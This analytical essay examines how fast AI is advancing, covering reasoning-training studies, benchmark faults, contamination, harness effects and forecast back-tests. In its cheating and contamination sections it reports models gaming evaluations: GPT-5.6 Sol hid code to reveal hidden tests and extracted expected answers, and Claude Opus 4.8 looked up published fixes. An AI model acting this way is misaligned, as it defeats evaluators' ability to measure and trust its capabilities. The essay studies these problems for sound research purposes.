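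Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's. He compares progress at OpenAI with forecasts, while METR compares progress at Anthropic with Anthropic's own past. Progress can fall well short of an ambitious forecast and still be faster than before. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable detail, so nobody outside it knows whether its progress also falls short of forecasts.

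Naam's argument is a better objection to predictions of full automation than to METR's estimate of the current speed-up. Building a better model is messy work, but a researcher can still do it faster with an assistant that handles only short, well-defined pieces. To take over a whole project, a model would have to manage long, poorly defined tasks, and Naam's data suggest that this ability is growing slowly. METR cautions, however, that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

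### How deliberate delays affect the evidence

Anthropic has begun deliberately slowing the loop in which AI helps to build AI. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on research for future models, except safety research. Amodei wants the US Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

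A wait that long would matter a lot, because Anthropic's last three internal models finished training only a month or two apart. Researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime, but they would benefit less from each improvement.

These delays will also make the second speed-up harder for outsiders to test. A slower rise in public scores during 2027 could mean that the faster rate has ended, that Anthropic has held back training, or that it is keeping its best models to itself. To tell these apart, forecasters would need to know when Anthropic finishes its internal models as well as when it releases them.

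## Whether reasoning training teaches new abilities or draws out existing ones

Researchers disagree about how far reasoning training can take a given model. A base model sometimes solves problems that it usually gets wrong. If reinforcement learning only makes these rare successes frequent, its gains will stop once the model reliably solves everything the base model could occasionally solve, and further progress will need better base models. If the training can also produce abilities that the base model lacked, that limit does not apply.

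### Counting what a model could solve

Researchers study this question by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. A large k shows how many problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. Suppose that after training the model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

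| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts.

In practice, researchers generate n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

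where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − 0.8³ would give 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average, whereas the formula is unbiased.

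When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise. Many published curves end at this point, so they are noisiest at the largest k, the value that matters most for this debate.

### The case for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reasoning training. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming tasks and questions about diagrams.

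The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. One trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its base model solved all 19 and four others.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
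|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the fall in pass@256 on new problems came after step 150. By then the model was still improving quickly on its training problems but hardly at all on new ones, which suggests overtraining on a small set. When the team compared six training algorithms, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new problems, and all six did on the easier benchmark MATH-500. The study is good evidence that ordinary reasoning training enables a model to solve few additional problems, but weaker evidence that it necessarily makes the model unable to solve others.

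A model of this size can learn to exceed the ceiling when trained another way. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much larger R1, a method called distillation. The distilled model beat its base model at every k.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

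*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reasoning training, at up to 1,024 attempts. A smaller DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but it had little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva.

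Wen and colleagues also explain why checking only the answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10%, and the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.34. Sound attempts average 0.56 above this and unsound ones 0.24 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But this works only if the model already makes some sound attempts, so it is compatible with a ceiling set by the model's existing abilities.

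Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base models' reach on AIME, but they can't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that their base model had solved. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, as did five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where answers are very hard to guess because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

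### Longer and broader training

The early experiments may have been too short or too narrow to produce new abilities. NVIDIA's ProRL project tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's solutions. A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Such training often penalises a model for moving too far from a fixed copy of itself. NVIDIA periodically replaced the copy with the current model so that the model could keep changing. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

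Those gains are for k = 1, so they are not evidence about a ceiling. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL and other trained models with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 per logic puzzle. Four of Wu's co-authors had also worked on the ProRL paper, so the testers were not hostile outsiders. The table counts the questions each model solved at least once, before and after reasoning training.

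| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL's second version solved only 6% of the questions that its starting model had failed. Its losses, the questions that only the starting model solved, were larger, but some of these may have been lucky guesses by the starting model. Wu and colleagues found that the trained models' final answers were less varied, which makes a correct guess less likely. With 8,192 attempts, random guessing would solve almost every AIME problem. The starting model beat ProRL's first version on AIME 2024 by 93% to 83% with that many attempts, but this is therefore weak evidence of lost ability. The small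 differences for the Phi-4 model are also weak evidence, since two batches of answers from the same model would differ a little too.

On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The ceiling view predicts this pattern. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version stayed ahead of the original model even at the largest number of attempts tested.

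Two studies help explain why gains and losses occur together. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the average hid the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks in the experiment. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common. Sampling probably causes part of the harm. An answer that appears in 1% of attempts is missing from 85% of groups of sixteen, so training rarely reinforces it.

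### Tasks on which the starting model scores zero

A clearer test starts with tasks that a model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built one from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

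Pass-or-fail training achieved nothing, as expected when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before suddenly rising to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

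Zero successes in 12,800 attempts don't prove that the model could never have solved one of the puzzles, since its true success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,000 if they were equally hard. Even so, improving from at most that rate to nearly every time is a new ability for practical purposes. The stronger reservation is that, in the team's wider experiments, trained models mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution, though they coped with harder versions of familiar tasks and with new combinations of skills.

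Besides partial credit, training on easier versions of a task can help a model that always fails at it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested a model that could not solve a path-finding puzzle at its hardest setting, and found that it began to do so after easier versions were mixed into its training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning combined skills into new ones, provided earlier training had already taught the separate skills.

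Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from how errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, as they do in METR's longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete a 60-step solution about once in two billion attempts. At 95% per step, it would do so about once in 22. Training would have improved only steps the model could already do, but that would be enough to bring the whole solution within reach. On this account, drawing out existing skills can produce new abilities if developers have easier problems for training the steps.

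### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report surprising evidence in *Spurious Rewards* that training draws out existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual method but gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded and 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

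Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing out solutions as computer code, without running the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%, which implies a starting score of about 49%. If the accuracy of each type of answer stayed the same, switching entirely to code would add only 11.5 points, so the increased use of code can explain little more than half of the gain from random rewards.

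In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm limits how far a token's probability can change. The algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit can only restrict decreases in that token's probability. Over many random rewards, tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

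Other researchers attribute the gains from flawed rewards to contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found evidence that Qwen2.5 models had seen widely used test problems during pretraining. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original performance. Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest contamination. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, their flawed rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

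The measured gain from training also depends on the untrained model's starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a poor prompt can make the untrained model look worse than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that, to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains from random rewards as an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts and models.

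Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. This is a problem for the wider debate because researchers have relied heavily on Qwen, including in the main comparisons by Yue and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which both used Qwen2.5. If a base model has memorised some test solutions, it will occasionally reproduce them in a thousand attempts, and its pass@k will overstate how well it can reason. Contamination therefore makes training appear to add less than it did. This is one reason to give extra weight to the Manufactoria experiment, although it also used a Qwen model.

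### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of these studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than a frontier model receives. Even at full theoretical speed, NVIDIA's 16,000 chip-hours would amount to about 6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning. The results show what common open methods do to small models, but not what would happen with a hundred or a thousand times as much reinforcement learning.

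Frontier developers can also combine methods that these experiments studied separately. They can give partial credit, arrange problems from easy to hard, and train a new base model on the best solutions from an old reasoning model. With the last method, the new model could start out able to solve problems that the old one solved only rarely. Successive generations of models could therefore exceed the limit of a single training run, although developers would have to keep improving their base models and finding suitable problems.

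If frontier models reach problems they never solve, and nobody can grade their progress, pass-or-fail training may stall as it did for the small models on Manufactoria. This is more likely in research than in programming, where tests can often measure partial success.

Even if the base model limits what training can achieve, that limit could be too high to matter for years. A frontier base model might solve many research problems once in a million attempts, and training could then keep producing impressive gains without adding any strictly new ability. When a trained system solves a problem that no person had solved, the result doesn't show whether its base model could have found the solution by luck. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base models behind their leading systems.

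### An experiment that would settle the matter

A developer could settle much of this question with one large base model whose training data it knows. It would need several hundred new problems whose answers are hard to guess and easy for a program to check, such as programs with hidden tests or proofs in Lean. The developer would first let the base model try each problem a great many times, using the best prompts it could find. It would then train copies of that model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on other problems, without adding solutions from stronger models, and test them on the problems the base model had never solved. Sampling the base model again on those unsolved problems would show how many of the apparent gains come from luck.

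The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. If a model fails a problem n times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts. Testing 200 problems this way, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take 600 billion tokens, about 14,000 times as many as o4-mini used for its FrontierMath run.

If the trained copies solved almost none of these problems, forecasters should expect gains from reasoning training to depend on better base models. If they kept solving more with each increase in reinforcement learning, the base model would not be the limit, and forecasters could focus more on the supply of training problems and computing power.

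## How much of a higher score comes from the test, the tools or the computing budget

All the main views on the pace of AI progress rely on benchmark scores, and a score can rise without any improvement in the model. The benchmark's makers may correct its questions, the model may have had access to the answers, or the testers may give the model better software or more computing time. Researchers can find out how much each factor matters by keeping the model the same and changing one thing at a time.

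*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) compares the scores of GPT-4, the leading model of 2024, on the original and corrected versions of a benchmark of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected version, although the corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's old 49% would wrongly count those eight points as progress.

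### Faulty problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the old version marked every correct solution to those 19 problems wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on it. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the correction raised every model's score but left their ranking much the same.

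The correction could substantially change a single system's score without any change to the system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system in which several AI agents work on a problem in parallel and review one another's work. In a blind test by Epoch AI, it solved 23 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, or 48%. The new version has 41 private problems. If the system had failed all seven of the removed problems, its 23 solutions would now give it 56%. If it could also solve eight more problems now that Epoch AI has corrected them, its score would be 76%.

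Some physics benchmarks had even more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after experts removed flawed questions and corrected the marking. In three other benchmarks, the experts blamed the question or the grader for 148 of the 152 audited cases, and the model for four. However, auditing only failures can only raise scores, because nobody checks for wrong answers that were marked correct.

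OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. According to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138 tasks. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required a detail the task description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.

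These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The next table shows how impossible tasks can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Its last column measures progress on the logistic scale behind the ECI, as the change in ln(p/(1 − p)).

| True rise on sound tasks | Measured rise if 16% of tasks are impossible | Share of the gain in ability that remains visible |
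|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 4% to 17% | 98% |
| 20% to 50% | 17% to 42% | 92% |
| 50% to 80% | 42% to 67% | 75% |
| 80% to 95% | 67% to 80% | 42% |

Impossible tasks barely affect the trend while scores are low, but near the top they hide more than half of the gain.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and identified 200 broken ones, while a separate group of engineers identified 249. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so roughly 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks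 have tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions.

Tests that are too strict lower a score, and tests that are too weak raise it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found both kinds of error in benchmarks of proofs written in Lean. Two AI provers solved none of 20 faulty problems, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were easier than intended lowered scores. The two kinds of error can cancel in a single score and still make improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and another 10% accept any answer. A model that solves half of the sound tasks still scores 50%, but a rise from 10% to 90% on the sound tasks appears as a rise from 18% to 82%.

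### Answers the model has already seen

A direct test for contamination is to prompt a model for details it could produce only if its training data included the solution. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, varying the prompts over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's identification number.

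GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered when the software had introduced an option that the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months. Some could have been lucky guesses, but memory more likely explains most of them.

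To estimate how much remembering solutions raises a model's score, researchers compare its results on the original problems with its results on altered or newly written ones. They might change the numbers in a problem and recalculate the answer, or ask specialists to write similar problems after the model has finished training. If a model solves 90% of the originals and 75% of equally hard variants, familiarity may account for about 15 percentage points. The main difficulty is making sure the new problems are as hard as the originals.

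FrontierMath allows a similar comparison because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18%) and ten of the 20 it didn't have (50%). Training on the solutions should have produced the opposite result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems in two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI didn't have.

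This is good evidence against a large advantage from access, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The 20 held-back problems may be easier or contain fewer errors. Models from Google or Anthropic would be a useful control, because those companies don't have the solutions to either group.

Newly written problems avoid contamination more reliably. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a new set of problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in the same month. The gap between these scores does not measure contamination, because the two tests differ in much more than the age of their problems and each First Proof problem is worth 10 points.

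A model with access to tools can also look up answers during a test. The website Hyrax (2026) describes a study in which Cursor tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Attempts that used a retrieved fix had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14. The model could therefore apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

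### Tools and memory

The harness can matter more than the choice of model. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses and reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The harnesses differed mainly in how much information they kept from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so they still fit in the model's working memory.

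OpenAI had investigated the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). After every move, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out much of the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing its software at its best, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap when it tested Astra.

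The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. This table gives Astra's score and the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
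| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort the adapter added 36 points, and at low effort it added 80.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains how this led to a misleading comparison. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so 55 points of the apparent 92-point rise came with the new model and the other 37 came from the change of harness.

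The standard score is the right one for a trend, because earlier models have scores under similar conditions and the same rules apply to every company's models. The adapter score is a better guide to what customers can do with Astra. Adapter scores would also give a valid trend if ARC Prize tested older models with the adapter. The standard harness has a weakness, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. If developers rely more on such training, standard scores will increasingly understate what their models can do.

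### The computing budget

Better software often uses more computation too, which makes their effects hard to separate. Google's co-mathematician scored 48% on the old Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored 19% by itself. The full system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas Epoch AI's standard test ends after a million tokens. Better organisation and more computation both contributed to the 29-point gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much each added.

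Epoch AI's own test conditions have changed too. In November 2025 it raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Models that took the standard test when Tier 4 came out in July 2025 had a tenth of that budget, and Epoch AI retested only a selection of recent, strong models.

Giving a model several attempts also uses more computing. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six, so together the runs solved eight (17%). In the physics study, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79% over four attempts at each question but got 91% of the questions right at least once. Users benefit from these extra successes only if they can tell which answer is correct.

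A rise in the best scores can therefore partly reflect a rise in spending. On the mathematics exam that Ord studied, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. If the scores follow a logistic curve, the first tenfold increase takes o1 from 20% to 50%. If the record on that exam rose from 20% to 50% in a year when the budget per problem grew tenfold, o1 could have set both records.

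But more spending doesn't always bring a higher score. Astra's best run in the standard harness was also its cheapest, probably because more reasoning per move let it finish the games in fewer moves. Using a large budget well is also an ability, and a weak model may gain very little from ten times as many tokens. Forecasters still need to know how much each score cost.

ARC Prize publishes costs alongside scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses lines to connect each model's results at different levels of reasoning, and these lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases. ARC Prize's yearly contests strictly limit computation, so higher spending is unlikely to explain most of the rise in the winning ARC-AGI-2 score from 24% to 91%.

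### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

Models can also raise their scores by exploiting flaws in a test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

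| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest. Even at METR's fastest published rate, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would take more than a year to grow that much.

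Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining tasks barely constrain the estimate, whose upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

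Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. That may be a sensible basis for a safety assessment, but because the conclusion assumes the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

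The result was so sensitive partly because METR has only 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours. A model with a horizon above 16 hours should pass most of the shorter tasks, so its estimate depends on a few results. Even without cheating, this shortage would hide differences between the strongest models. METR could reduce the problem by adding longer tasks, but timing skilled people on work that takes days or weeks is slow.

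### Which errors change the trend

An error that affects earlier and later scores equally cancels when the scores are compared. The effects of harness and budget largely cancel when testers keep both the same. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is therefore stronger evidence of progress than the jump to 99.9%.

Contamination and looking up answers are more likely to inflate the measured rate of progress, because published solutions have more time to enter the training data of newer models, and newer models are usually better at using search tools. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro should have hidden progress near the top, yet the best score was higher than a model could get from the sound tasks alone. The rise on SWE-bench Pro is therefore the least reliable of those discussed here.

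Faulty problems and a shortage of hard tasks mostly hide progress. When a benchmark's makers correct the faults, a chart that joins the old and new scores shows a sudden jump, even though the AI systems had improved earlier.

Epoch AI's corrections to Tier 4 can explain only part of the rise in scores. The best model of July 2025 solved two or three of the 48 private problems. Even if it could also have solved all 12 problems that were later corrected, it would have scored at most 37% on the new version, far below Astra's 97.6%. The tenfold increase in the token budget probably helped more, but nobody has tested that model on the corrected problems with the larger budget.

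Larger computing budgets have probably inflated estimates of the general rate of progress since 2024 more than any other error, because spending per answer rose just as the ECI trend became steeper. Faults in nearly saturated benchmarks make progress look slower, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal.

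## How benchmark forecasts have fared when tested

A forecasting method can look good because its designers have already seen the scores it is meant to predict. In a back-test, researchers hide the data after some past date, use the method to forecast from the rest, and compare the forecast with the actual results. Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test because nobody can adjust them afterwards.

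### A line that stops just before reasoning models

Ho and colleagues chose the most difficult date they could for their back-test. They fitted a straight line to frontier ability scores up to the start of September 2024, less than two weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, and extended it by a year. Its predictions were slightly too low. The models that set records over the following year were reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

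How far the forecast misses depends on which scores are used. The next table repeats the exercise with the record-setting models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data and adds a second line that stops a year later.

| Records used to fit the line | Rise per year | Model to predict | Predicted ECI | Later ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.3 points | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 131 | 150 |
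| o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.0 points | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162 | 162 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.0 points | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 165 | About 167 |

The first line misses by 19 points, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. The second line is almost exactly right after ten months and about 2 points too low after 13.

Ho and colleagues' result may be milder partly because of where their series starts. Adding one weak model from February 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B, makes the first line four times as steep and raises its prediction for GPT-5 to 140. That is still 10 points too low, and a forecast that moves by 9 points when one old model is added is not very reliable. Both lines also benefit from hindsight, because Epoch AI estimated these scores in 2026 using later results that a real forecaster would not have had.

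A straight-line forecast works as long as the computing power, better data and better methods that developers add each year together contribute about as much progress as they did the year before. Reasoning training was a new source of gains, and earlier scores couldn't show how large those gains would be. Once a few reasoning models had come out, a line through their scores reflected the new rate and predicted the following year well.

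A forecaster would have needed evidence about the causes of progress, such as what developers were working on, to anticipate the 2024 break in the trend. But such evidence also produces false alarms. In 2025, the cost of reinforcement learning gave forecasters good reason to expect a slowdown, yet those who ignored it and extrapolated the trend forecast the next year more accurately.

### The trend line meets GPT-6 Astra

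Epoch AI's trend line has been tested once on a model outside the data used to fit it. Fitted to record scores up to Claude Fable 5's, it predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, whose release began that day, scored about 167, within the interval.

This was an easy test to pass. A new record in early September would have been about 164 if the frontier had returned to its old rate of 6 points a year after Fable 5, and about 169 if progress had doubled to 28 points a year. The interval contains both numbers, so Astra's score is compatible with a sharp slowdown, a sharp speed-up or no change.

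For 1 January 2027 the line gives 170, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.4. This forecast won't test the line much either, since growth of only 6 points a year from Astra's score would lead to about 169. The forecast is also for a model that sets a new record, so it can be tested only if one comes out around that date.

The interval allows for errors in the models' scores, uncertainty about the slope and the usual scatter of models around the line. It is too narrow because it leaves out the chance that the trend will change again, as it did in 2024. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, because the modern data contain only one clear example of such a change.

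Anyone who grades these forecasts also has to choose an edition of the index. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores in each new edition, so Astra could move onto the line, or further above it, without anyone testing it again. A fair check would compare the line with the later models' scores from a single edition and report how much the older scores had changed.

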